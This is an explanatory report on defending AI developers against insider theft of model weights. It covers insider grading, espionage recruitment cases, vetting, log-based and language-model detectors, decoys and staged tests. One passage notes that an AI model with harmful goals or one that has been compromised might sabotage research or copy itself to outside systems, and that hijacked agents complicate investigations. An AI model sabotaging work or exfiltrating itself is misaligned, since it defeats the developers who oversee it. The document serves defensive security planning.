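Insiders differ mainly in what they can already access, while outside attackers differ mainly in their resources. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, graded insiders by access in May 2025. A basic insider has neither lasting nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access or can request temporary access. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because it describes access rather than skill. A researcher who works with the weights would count as sophisticated even without any hacking ability, while a skilled hacker in the finance department would usually count as basic.

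The policy also mentions state-compromised insiders but does not define them. The term most naturally means people whom a government has recruited, coerced or planted. It describes an insider's connection to a government, so it can apply to either of the other two grades. A state could compromise the hacker in finance as well as the researcher.

Anthropic used these grades to limit which attackers it committed to protect against under its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections that the policy required for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The standard covered basic insiders, criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. It excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, and states that target Anthropic specifically. Earlier versions had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according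 to Anthropic's published history of the policy.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but a risk report it issued that month still left sophisticated insiders out of scope (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Anthropic explained that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had made so far.

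ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, though their names are easy to confuse. RAND's example of an insider whom SL3 should stop is a senior member of the research team, who might well have the access that puts an insider outside ASL-3's scope. Anthropic narrowed the threat ASL-3 covers by amending a footnote, though it did publish the change. A nuclear operator cannot narrow its design basis threat this way.

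Grading people by their access to weights misses other kinds of insider. Neither Ding's theft of Google's files nor the recorder at OpenAI required access to weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, uses somewhat wider criteria. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, with more intensive vetting and monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the highest level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they may not be there alone.

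### The SL5 threat model and AI as an insider

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They take their adversary from RAND's OC5 and focus on a developer whose AI can do nearly all of the developer's research. A rival state might want to steal such a system, or to stop the developer from having it.

Their list of things to protect is therefore longer than RAND's. It includes models, research and software, as well as what goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and what comes out, which an attacker could use to imitate it. They want to preserve integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Different parts of the US government's rules for secure facilities apply depending on whether the company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of ideas.

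The draft also treats AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, since a model with harmful goals, or one that an attacker has compromised, might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems. It contains no measures aimed specifically at this threat, although many of the defences against states would help.

AI also changes what a human insider can do. Employees increasingly work through AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, and an agent may hold its user's credentials. An agent can search far more material than its user could read, such as OpenAI's shared code repository. Agents may also have wider access than their users. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to the code could show users information from compartments they aren't authorized to access. Delaney and colleagues add that staff sometimes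 have models more capable than any on sale, including versions without the usual safety filters.

Investigators may struggle to tell whether a suspicious action was the work of the employee, the employee's agent or an outsider who had taken over the agent. A sensible grading would consider everything an employee's agents can reach, as well as what the employee can open personally. An employee who has no access to the weights, but whose agent can request it, would then rank above a basic insider.

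### An opponent for an imaginary developer

The imaginary company with the bribable engineer can now have a name, Larkfield, and a proper opponent. Larkfield has 800 employees, thirty of whom can request temporary access to the systems that process its newest model's weights. It chooses an OC4 adversary because leading states run such operations routinely. It leaves OC5 out as more than it could hope to defeat, but, unlike a nuclear operator, it has no agreement that the government will deal with whatever lies above the ceiling. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. Larkfield simply assumes the motive and specifies the rest:

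Larkfield's adversary is a foreign intelligence service mounting a standard operation (OC4), with up to a hundred people, $10 million and twelve months. It wants to get a complete copy of the newest model's weights onto computers Larkfield does not control. It would rather stay hidden, but it will accept discovery once the copy is out. It has zero-days for two widely used programs and can intercept communications abroad, but it starts with no hidden access to Larkfield's hardware or network. It has bribed one research engineer, who can request temporary access to the systems that process the weights and runs two AI agents with the same permissions. The engineer will copy files and lie to colleagues but will not recruit anyone else. The service can make three attempts within the year and use what it learns from each in the next. It will not use violence or threats, tamper with the model, or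 get help from Larkfield's own government.

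## How are insiders recruited, and what does counterintelligence do about it?

Larkfield simply assumed that a foreign service had bribed one of its engineers. A real service might need months or years to do that, which would give colleagues or security staff chances to notice. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spies, depends on using those chances.

### From a harmless favour to a secret

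*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) describes six steps that CIA officers follow. The officer first spots someone who could supply what the service needs, then assesses what that person has access to and what might persuade them. Next, the officer develops a relationship, often by doing small favours such as helping with a visa, before recruiting the person to spy. The officer then trains and handles the recruit, setting tasks and collecting the results. Finally, the officer passes the recruit to a colleague or ends the relationship.

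Cuba recruited Ana Montes in much this way. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) traces her case from 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Department of Justice and a student at Johns Hopkins University. A fellow student who was helping Cuban intelligence apparently knew that she opposed American policy in Latin America. That summer the student asked whether she would meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated. In December she had dinner in New York with a Cuban intelligence official and agreed to help. She secretly traveled to Cuba in March 1985 and joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later that year. She spied there until the FBI arrested her in 2001.

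A recruiter's first request is typically for something non-public but not secret. Burkett's classic example is an internal telephone directory. Someone who has handed one over finds it easier to hand over the next thing, because refusing would mean admitting that the first was wrong. A request for model weights would come late in this process, so training staff to expect one from a stranger does not prepare them for the earlier requests.

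Some spies skip the early steps by volunteering. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, offered himself to Soviet military intelligence in 1979 by delivering a package to one of its officers. Aldrich Ames of the CIA walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Nobody approached either man first, so training staff to report suspicious approaches would not have helped.

### Why people agree

Intelligence officers traditionally group the motives for spying under the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Caught spies mention money most often. In a study that Burkett cites, 47% of the American spies active in the 32 years after 1947 said they did it for money, as did 74% of those exposed in the 1980s. Montes acted out of ideology and took no salary from Cuba. Ego covers officers who were passed over for promotion and want revenge as well as recognition.

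CIA training discourages coercion because people who spy under threat are resentful and do only enough to avoid punishment. Those problems matter less to a service that needs someone to copy one file than to one that wants years of reports, so a company guarding model weights shouldn't take the CIA's reluctance as a sign that its employees are safe from coercion.

Burkett thinks MICE leads officers to look for weaknesses and miss how people come to cooperate. He proposes using six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Ames's case shows the difference between having a weakness and being persuaded to cooperate. He went to the Soviet embassy for a single payment of $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy. The Soviet officer who met him, Victor Cherkashin, paid without making any threat, then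 said that his main concern was Ames's safety and asked how he could protect Ames without knowing who might inform on him. In response to this appeal to his fear of exposure, Ames wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union.

There is less evidence for this revision than for the principles themselves. Cialdini's experiments tested, for example, whether people agree to a request more readily after hearing a more demanding one, and Burkett applies the principles to espionage mainly by reinterpreting old cases. Still, the revision is useful to scenario writers because it describes what a recruiter does, while MICE describes only the recruit.

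Grievance gets more attention now than it did in the original list. RUSI's *Poking the Bear* describes videos the CIA has published for Russians disillusioned with their government. Such videos let a service appeal to the grievances of people it has not yet spotted.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, try to explain how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. Their model has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

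- Predispositions are what the person brings to the job, such as a disorder that affects judgement, trouble getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or contacts and travel that link the person to an adversary.
- Stressors are events that put pressure on the person, such as a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
- Concerning behaviour is what others can see, including security violations, arguments and unreported foreign trips.
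- Poor organisational response means that managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or react so harshly that they make things worse.

The risk rises as these factors accumulate. Very few employees show all of them, and a sensible intervention can stop even those people from becoming insider threats.

The studies behind the model started with people who had offended, so their figures alone can't be used to predict who will offend. In a 2010 study, 92% of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government, and 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for some concerning behaviour. An employer would also need to know how many honest people have had a bad review or an argument with a colleague. Over a long career, most of them probably have.

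Spies are also very rare. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (2022), a review of research at the US defence department's centre for personnel security, reports just over 200 convicted American spies since the Second World War, among more than 20 million people with security clearances. A checklist that identified 90% of those spies and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 180 spies and 200,000 innocent people. If the true number of spies were ten times higher, it would still flag more than a hundred innocent people for each spy it caught. Nobody knows the rate at AI companies, where a few hundred people may be of great interest to several states, but no employer has a checklist nearly that accurate.

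Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established". They offer the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to attention and for deciding which cases to investigate first. In a later update, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw adds stressors that affect whole organisations, such as mergers and redundancies, and describes tools that take between twenty minutes and two hours to score a person. He still calls the model a useful heuristic and not a definitive method.

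### What colleagues saw

Hanssen's colleagues repeatedly saw him break rules. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), found that he spied in three periods between 1979 and 2001 and betrayed dozens of sources, at least three of whom were executed. In the early 1990s he broke into colleagues' computers and read secret files, then reported the intrusion as proof that the system was insecure, and nobody questioned this. Later, technicians caught him trying to install password-breaking software. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody recorded the incident in his personnel or security file.

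Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, went to a supervisor in 1990 because Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the inspectors concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. He dismissed it, partly because no rule required him to pass it on and no office collected such reports. The FBI later spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer while looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. The inspectors thought the FBI was reluctant to suspect its own staff.

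Montes gave people much less to report. Her first background investigation was entirely favourable, and she later passed a polygraph (lie detector) test. At the DIA she won awards and promotions. Colleagues knew her views on Cuba and Nicaragua, but apparently nobody thought them extreme enough to worry about. When an investigator asked about her loyalty, she replied, correctly, that citizens have the right to disagree with their government. In 1996 one DIA employee raised a concern about her, but a security review found too little reason to investigate further.

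In hindsight, the critical path fits Hanssen fairly well, although he had no drink, drug or gambling problem. It fits Montes badly. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, she and Hanssen shared a dour manner, poor social skills and a sense of intellectual superiority, but so do plenty of honest people. A better reporting system might have caught Hanssen years earlier, but it is harder to say whether it would have caught Montes. One defence counterintelligence official told the inspectors, "We only really catch the dumb spies," and said that Montes was caught through luck.

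### Failures at other guarded places

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected cases of failure at intelligence agencies, banks, armies and nuclear sites so that nuclear operators could learn from them. They argue that organisations with carefully selected staff tend to believe that insiders are a threat only to other organisations.

Their account of Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, shows how obvious warning signs can fail to prompt action. Hasan had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, and Hasan was about to move to another base, where he would be someone else's responsibility. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew about his emails to a foreign terrorist, but each thought the other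 was monitoring them.

Insiders also learn when a defence is not working. At a Russian institute that stored weapons-grade nuclear material, staff had to pass through two radiation detectors. Every Thursday, the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive detector, so staff switched it off that day. Any employee planning a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. Security staff are insiders too. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts.

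About 10% of the crimes in that database involved several insiders working together. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Larkfield also assumed a lone insider, an engineer who would recruit nobody else. That is reasonable for a first exercise, but a successful defense would show only that the company can withstand one insider acting alone.

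### Countermeasures and what to test

Vetting before hiring is meant to keep out people who already work for an adversary or have a record of betraying trust. It would have stopped few of the known American spies. According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, all of them appear to have joined the government without ill intent except Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she joined the DIA. Vetting may still have turned away or deterred other people, and the count leaves out planted spies who were never caught. AI companies also face the applicants with false identities whom Anthropic reported. A scenario about vetting should test whether an invented person with a plausible career can get hired, and how soon that person could reach anything sensitive.

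Most insiders turn after they join, so an employer also has to keep reviewing its staff. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances every five years. Some spies saw this as five years in which to misbehave, and planned to leave before the next review. Hanssen was reinvestigated only once in 25 years. Continuous vetting instead checks sources such as arrest and financial records regularly, but it still relies on colleagues to report what those records don't contain. Many don't, out of loyalty, fear of retaliation or a belief that somebody else already has. Larkfield's scenario could give a manager, the travel desk and the IT department one worrying fact each about the engineer. It should show whether anyone connects the three facts, and how long that takes.

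Compartmentation limits what an insider can take when vetting and review have both failed. Hanssen read Soviet espionage files in an unmonitored file room while he was assigned to a criminal squad. Years later he searched the FBI's case system for secret investigations and for his own name, and nobody checked the logs. The Webster commission, which reviewed FBI security after his arrest, found that the bureau had failed to properly restrict about 500 sensitive cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*. Compartmentation did limit Montes in her first job, at the Department of Justice, where she could see particular documents only when her duties required it. She realised she would need a different job to be of much use to Cuba.

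Compartmentation also helps investigators after a leak. When the Soviets arrested the FBI's two best sources in the KGB, the bureau couldn't work out which of its own employees had known about them, so it investigated none. In a scenario, the red team should therefore first find out how much the engineer and the engineer's AI agents can read outside their own project. The company's investigators should then try to list everyone who could have taken a given stolen document.

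A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together for sensitive actions such as exporting weights, which should stop an insider acting alone. In Nevo's example of fifty employees with access, the chance of at least one leaker is almost two-thirds, but the chance of at least two is about 26%. With only five employees, the chance of at least two falls to about 0.4%. The benefit could be larger, because two dishonest colleagues would still have to find each other, but it disappears if an adversary deliberately targets both people. In 2004, robbers in Northern Ireland stole £26 million from a bank whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They kidnapped the managers' families and forced the managers to help.

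Larkfield's engineer has no accomplice and must get the second approval by deception. The scenario should test whether the second approver examines the request or approves it out of habit, and whether one of the engineer's own AI agents could give the approval instead. Bunn and Sagan recommend that red teams also look for ways a small group of insiders could steal material. Here, that would mean running the scenario again with two corrupt employees.

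Exit procedures are meant to stop people from taking things as they leave or using their access afterwards, though they can't remove what someone remembers. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure. They also describe how the US Army handled Chelsea Manning, an intelligence analyst who leaked a huge collection of secret documents in 2010. After a violent episode and a demotion, and with a discharge planned, the army took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to secret systems. How people are treated matters as well as how quickly their access is removed. A chief information officer who attacked a former employer's network years after being dismissed blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had behaved. Ding had taken Google's files well before he resigned, so a red-team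 scenario should include attempts to copy files both before and after the employee gives notice. Once the employee has left, the red team should test every account, key and AI agent that person used.

Even a loyal employee may give in to a threat against a child. Background checks cannot prevent this, so the company has to make it safe for employees to ask for help. According to Burkett, people often become vulnerable when they have made a mistake and believe only a foreign service can save them from punishment. An employee who can admit a mistake without certain ruin is harder to blackmail. Larkfield ruled out threats, so it needs a separate scenario in which a volunteer who knows it is an exercise reports that someone has threatened their relatives abroad. The exercise should show whether the company knows whom to call, and whether it can suspend the volunteer's access without treating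 them as a suspect.

### Suspicion by nationality

The most serious objection to vetting is that it turns into suspicion of people from particular countries. The critical-path model allows this, because Shaw and Sellers list emigration from an area associated with an adversary, and family visits there, as potential indicators of risk. A researcher from China who goes home to see ageing parents would meet both criteria without having done anything wrong. Shaw and Sellers even mention the summers Montes spent with her family in Puerto Rico, which is part of the United States, as an example of significant travel.

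The US Department of Justice launched its China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics accused of concealing Chinese funding or jobs from American agencies, rather than of spying. Several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen of MIT the following January. MIT Technology Review built a database of the initiative's cases in 2021 and found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage and that courts had convicted only about a quarter. Some of those not convicted lived abroad and had never faced trial. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said the programme had fed a harmful perception that the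 department treated people with ties to China differently, though he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions.

Defenders of such scrutiny can cite the assassination of Indira Gandhi, but neither her case nor Hasan's justifies treating birthplace as a warning sign in itself. After Gandhi ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in 1984, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she did not want to seem to distrust a whole community, and two of them killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for purely political reasons. They also report that some officers hesitated to discipline Hasan, a Muslim, for fear of seeming to discriminate. But Hasan's own statements were reason enough to act, whatever his religion, and the threat to Gandhi followed a specific event, the attack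 she had ordered.

Suspicion by nationality also misses insiders like Hanssen, a policeman's son from Chicago who went to Mass every day and spoke out against communism. It can also do harm, because, as Shaw warns, managers who overreact to innocent foreign contacts can increase the risk they are trying to reduce.

The best reply to the objection is to limit everyone's access in the same way. If no engineer can export the weights alone, the company has less need to guess which engineer might try. Compartmentation and the two-person rule apply equally to a bribed American and a threatened immigrant. The company still has to make some judgements about people, since someone must choose the few who get access. At the highest security levels, the law may limit that choice, because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. A company that adopts government-style vetting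 could end up adopting that restriction too. At lower levels, it can at least check whether its reviewers are fair by giving them case files that differ only in the employee's name and birthplace, and comparing their decisions.

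## How can defences against insiders be tested without a real one?

To measure how often it would notice a bribed engineer, Larkfield would need some employees it knew were thieves and others it knew were honest. No company has a supply of known thieves or can be sure that all its other employees are honest. Malicious insiders are rare, some are never caught, and employers keep quiet about many of those they do catch. *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* (Ben Salem and Stolfo, 2011) cites a survey of 523 security executives and law enforcement officials in which organisations had handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Researchers therefore have to test detectors (programs that search records of staff activity for signs of misuse) mostly on invented insiders.

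### What a flag is worth

A detector used within one company would flag far more honest people than malicious ones, like the imaginary checklist for American spies. Suppose one of 2,000 employees is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 20 honest employees, so the chance that a flagged person is malicious is about 0.9 / (0.9 + 20), or 4%. For a flag to be right half the time, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 honest employees.

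That result is from a single round. If the detector reassessed everyone each working day at the same error rate, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms a year.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose Larkfield applies such a check, equally accurate, to everyone the detector flagged. On average, only 0.2 of the 20 honest employees would fail both checks, while the malicious one would fail both 81% of the time. The probability that someone who failed both is malicious would be 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.2), or about 80%. But the chance of missing the malicious employee would rise from 10% to 19%.

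Two programs that read the same logs will often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag an engineer who works at night before a deadline. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the 20 honest people, someone who failed both checks would have only a 7% or 8% chance of being guilty. Asking a manager what the night work was for is a better second check, because the answer isn't in the logs.

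### Fictional thieves in real records

In the early 2010s DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, funded a large attempt to test detectors on real office activity. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, used records of about 5,500 people at a business they were not allowed to name. Monitoring software on each computer logged file use, emails, instant messages, printing and browsing, about 5.5 million actions a day. The researchers assumed that all the recorded activity was innocent.

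CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, led the separate red team that then added the insiders. The team based its scenarios on real cases and added fictional activity to the records of real employees whose normal work suited the role. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues explain in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* that the writers worked from fictional narratives. In the main scenario, three colleagues planned over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. September's data contained 13 planted insiders, active on 98 user-days (one person's activity on one day), and October's contained six, active on 44. The researchers received the answers only after producing their results.

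They ran 484 experiments. One method had an area under the curve (AUC), a common measure, of 0.979 on October's data, meaning it would rank a random planted user-day as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 98% of the time. But analysts start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time, and the same run put only two of the 44 planted user-days in its top 50 and 11 in its top 1,000. With more than 100,000 user-days in a month, a planted day can outrank nearly all the others and still have thousands of innocent ones above it.

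A detector designed to find one kind of plot, in which a leader recruits colleagues to steal, had a much lower AUC of 0.806 on September's data. It still put nine of the 98 planted user-days in its top 50, so it was probably more useful to an analyst. However, it excluded 33 of the 98 because they did not fit its assumptions.

Detectors that looked for suspicious web use did badly because the red team's thieves had not used the web much. If the red team had made them upload files instead of copying them to removable drives, the ranking of methods might have changed. Senator and colleagues concluded that such experiments need repeating with different planted insiders.

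### Invented companies

Real records are hard to share, so the same programme also paid for a simulation of a fictional company. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes its simulated employees, who have friendships, computers, interests, personalities and changing job satisfaction. In one scenario, after heavy layoffs in a team, a remaining member starts arriving late and uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. Because the researchers had no comparable real data, they chose most of the numbers behind this behaviour themselves.

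Synthetic data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of staff who use USB drives most often, but not that those people are more likely to be malicious, because the designers decided how malicious people behave in the simulation. The artificial records were also much cleaner than the real ones the programme later used.

The CERT data sets that came out of this work became the field's standard test, and detectors now do suspiciously well on them. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play the staff of 20-person companies for a month, and some agents carried out 15 kinds of attack alongside their ordinary work. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, against 0.99 on CERT's. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are right (precision), and a perfect score is 1. The new logs are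 clearly harder, but like CERT's, they are simulated.

### Language models as detectors

Much of the recent work uses language models to analyse the logs. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on a simulated firm with three insiders, whose activity produced 106 of its 2,904 records. Some models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms, so accuracy alone would be a poor basis for choosing between them. In one scenario, where the attacker telephones a colleague and then logs in to the colleague's account, the weaker models noticed the attack but blamed the colleague.

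A detector can catch most malicious activity and still be almost useless if it also flags most harmless activity. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had one language model rate the risk in runs of ten logged events and another classify the runs. On CERT data, their best system caught 94% of the malicious runs, but only 49% of the runs it flagged were malicious (its precision). Malicious runs made up 46% of the sample, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 46% and nearly the same F1 score (63% against 64%). The published figures imply that the system wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless runs.

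The harmless runs came from just before and after the attacks, which made the test harder. But they came from the same 99 malicious employees, so the sample contained no honest employees whom the system could wrongly accuse. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that precision would be lower on a realistic stream of activity. They used two small, older open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 could do.

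*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) describes a more realistic mix, in which 1% of the log messages come from insiders. But language models both wrote the messages and searched them, and a model may detect insider messages written by another model more easily than real ones.

A detector may flag misuse correctly but for the wrong reasons. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) audited detectors that score a day by how badly a language model predicts its record. The record describes the employee's position and simulated personality as well as their actions, so the score partly reflected who the employee was. When Angdembay used only the lines about behaviour, the chance that a day of misuse scored higher than the same person's ordinary days rose from 68% to 85%.

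The audit also examined patterns inside the model that might explain a flag. Removing them made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. An investigator who showed an employee such an explanation as evidence of bad intent would be overstating what it shows.

### Employees who play the thief

Google has tested a detector on its own staff. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe a system that the company has used since 2018 to find employees opening things that people in their position normally wouldn't. Training it required no examples of theft. The researchers took real records, such as Alice opening a design document and Bob opening a sales table, and swapped them to create false ones in which Alice opens the table and Bob the document. The model then learned to tell the real pairs from the swapped ones. In theory,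 this teaches it to rank each event by the ratio

P(action, context) / (P(action) × P(context)),

where the context is the employee's role and colleagues. A low ratio means that the action and the context occur together less often than chance would predict, which makes the event suspicious. A rarely opened document raises no alarm if the person opening it works with the people who normally do.

Fifteen employees volunteered to act as malicious insiders for two weeks, under supervision. They chose from four targets, one of which was Google's AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. They used the access they already had and did not take any data out of the company. If analysts had reviewed ten people a day, the system would have found three or four of the fifteen among more than 100,000 employees. The researchers assumed that analysts would recognise any attacker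 they reviewed, so the true figure could be lower. Still, a security team could manage ten reviews a day, whereas wrongly flagging 1% of such a workforce would produce a thousand suspects at a time.

The volunteers had instructions to look for information outside their normal area of work, which is the behaviour Facade is built to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching employees who steal files relevant to their own jobs, and Google relies on other defences for that. Linwei Ding was one such employee, since his job gave him access to the files he copied. Facade also doesn't cover AI agents. To reduce false alarms, it discards odd events when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time. This assumes that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, so Facade might miss a group of insiders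 on one team.

Other experiments have tried to isolate the effect of intent. In 2021 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, asked 150 of its employees to find sensitive internal information on a live network and send it out without getting caught. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups that did the same task with different intentions, one of them benign. Ben Salem and Stolfo similarly gave computer science students fifteen minutes at an absent colleague's computer. Some students got a story about money trouble and a grudge, others got one about a broken hard drive and an urgent deadline, and others got no particular reason to look. Including benign groups lets researchers see how honest people behave when they do something that looks odd, which they couldn't learn from a test with only thieves.

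An innocent student may not behave like a real thief. Ben Salem and Stolfo appeal to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people followed instructions that went against their own values. Those experiments suggest that volunteers will carry out the task, but volunteers don't fear prison and haven't spent months planning, so real insiders may be more careful or more panicky.

### Decoys and staged temptations

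A decoy is a file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, such as a folder that appears to contain model weights. Decoys avoid some of the difficulty of defining normal behaviour. In related experiments by Ben Salem and Stolfo, they exposed all the student intruders within ten minutes. However, those students were unfamiliar with the computer they were searching, whereas an engineer on the project might spot the fake.

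A decoy can be useful even if it often fails. Suppose one catches only half of malicious employees, but only one honest employee in 1,000 opens it by accident. Among the earlier 2,000 staff, with one malicious employee, that makes about two false alarms. The probability that a person who opened it is malicious would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 2), or 20%, five times the figure for the detector. The accident rate is a guess, and AI agents that search everything their users can reach could raise it sharply. Some decoys also send no signal if the thief reads them offline, according to *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception.

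An integrity test goes further by giving someone an opportunity to do wrong. *WiP* describes an experiment in which students played bankers, who could earn a larger commission by improperly referring customers to a private lender. The researchers mixed in especially tempting fake loan requests. When fakes made up a fifth of the list, the researchers detected all the improper referrals. The students were playing a game, so their choices are weak evidence of how many real bankers would cheat.

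IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a programme on subtler provocations called "active indicators", messages to staff that might draw a distinctive response from an insider. One example is a hint that certain file searches may attract notice, which an employee doing ordinary work would probably ignore. *Eye Tracking the Insider Threat* describes an attempt by University of Central Florida researchers to provoke revealing physical responses. An anxious but honest employee might react too, so these methods also need testing on large numbers of innocent people.

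### Testing a limit instead of a judgement

All of these experiments test detection, which depends on telling a thief from an honest colleague. Prevention is easier to test when it doesn't depend on that distinction. Suppose Larkfield lets nobody copy more than one gigabyte a day from the systems that hold the weights. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account can try to copy two gigabytes and see whether the limit stops the second. The result would be the same for a spy, so Larkfield doesn't need to know how real thieves behave or how many it employs. It can also measure how much the limit disrupts legitimate work by counting the legitimate jobs it blocks.

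The tester should look for ways around the limit. If the weights take up two terabytes, one account would need 2,000 days to copy them. Larkfield's bribed engineer runs two AI agents, and if each agent has its own allowance, copying would take about 670 days. All thirty people with access, working together without agents, could copy the weights in 67 days. The exercise should therefore check whether the limit applies to each person or each account, and whether backups and administrators are exempt.

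Passing such a test shows only that the routes the tester tried were closed. A limit on volume also doesn't protect algorithmic insights, so Larkfield still has to protect those by compartmentation.

### Deceit, surveillance and whistleblowers

Employees have reason to object to much of this, starting with the deception. Google's volunteers agreed to take part. Ben Salem and Stolfo needed approval from a university ethics board, which asked for the exact wording of their invitation to students and details of what data they would collect, from how many people and for how long. American institutions that receive federal research money must have such a review, but a company that secretly tempts its own staff may not need one.

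Larkfield could announce that it runs integrity tests, without saying when, and promise not to punish anyone who fails, but that promise would be hard to keep. If an engineer accepted a fake bribe to copy the weights, Larkfield could hardly leave the engineer in the same job, and it would never know whether anyone would have offered a real bribe. A safer test is to have a stranger ask employees for something minor, such as an internal telephone directory, and count how many report the request. Larkfield can check its reporting system this way without recording who stayed silent.

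Surveillance is harder to avoid, because a detector needs data about everyone. Google limits the data that its detector, Facade, uses. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Facade draws on records of potentially sensitive activity on company systems and excludes personal accounts and general browsing. It learns who works with whom partly from meetings, but ignores private ones. Google explains the method to its staff and checks that certain categories of employee are not over-represented among the people flagged, though the paper includes no figures from those checks. DARPA's programme collected much more, including emails and instant messages. It replaced names with codes and kept the data in a closed facility. Those protections are reasonable in research, but a working detector eventually has to identify the people it flags.

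How analysts follow up a flag also matters. Angdembay points to CERT guidance that separates noticing an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, and stresses confidentiality. When a flagged person has a 4% chance of being guilty, the analyst should first look for an innocent explanation, and can ask a manager for help without saying that anyone is under suspicion.

The benefits of monitoring are better documented than its effect on trust. In its first weeks, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody at Google had suspected. Neither Kantchelian and colleagues nor Senator and colleagues measured whether monitoring made staff resentful or less willing to speak up. Resentment would itself be a security problem, because insiders often act out of a grievance.

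Whistleblowers are the hardest case, because someone gathering evidence of wrongdoing may open sensitive files outside their own area, just as Google's volunteers did. A detector that uses only records of which files people open can't distinguish whistleblowers from thieves. Larkfield could give staff a reporting channel that its security team cannot monitor, and have someone outside the management chain review any alert about a person who has used it. It should also use decoys that would tempt a thief, such as fake model weights, and avoid ones like a fake file called "unreported safety incidents", which would mostly catch potential whistleblowers.

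## How do physical security tests measure whether an intruder would be stopped?

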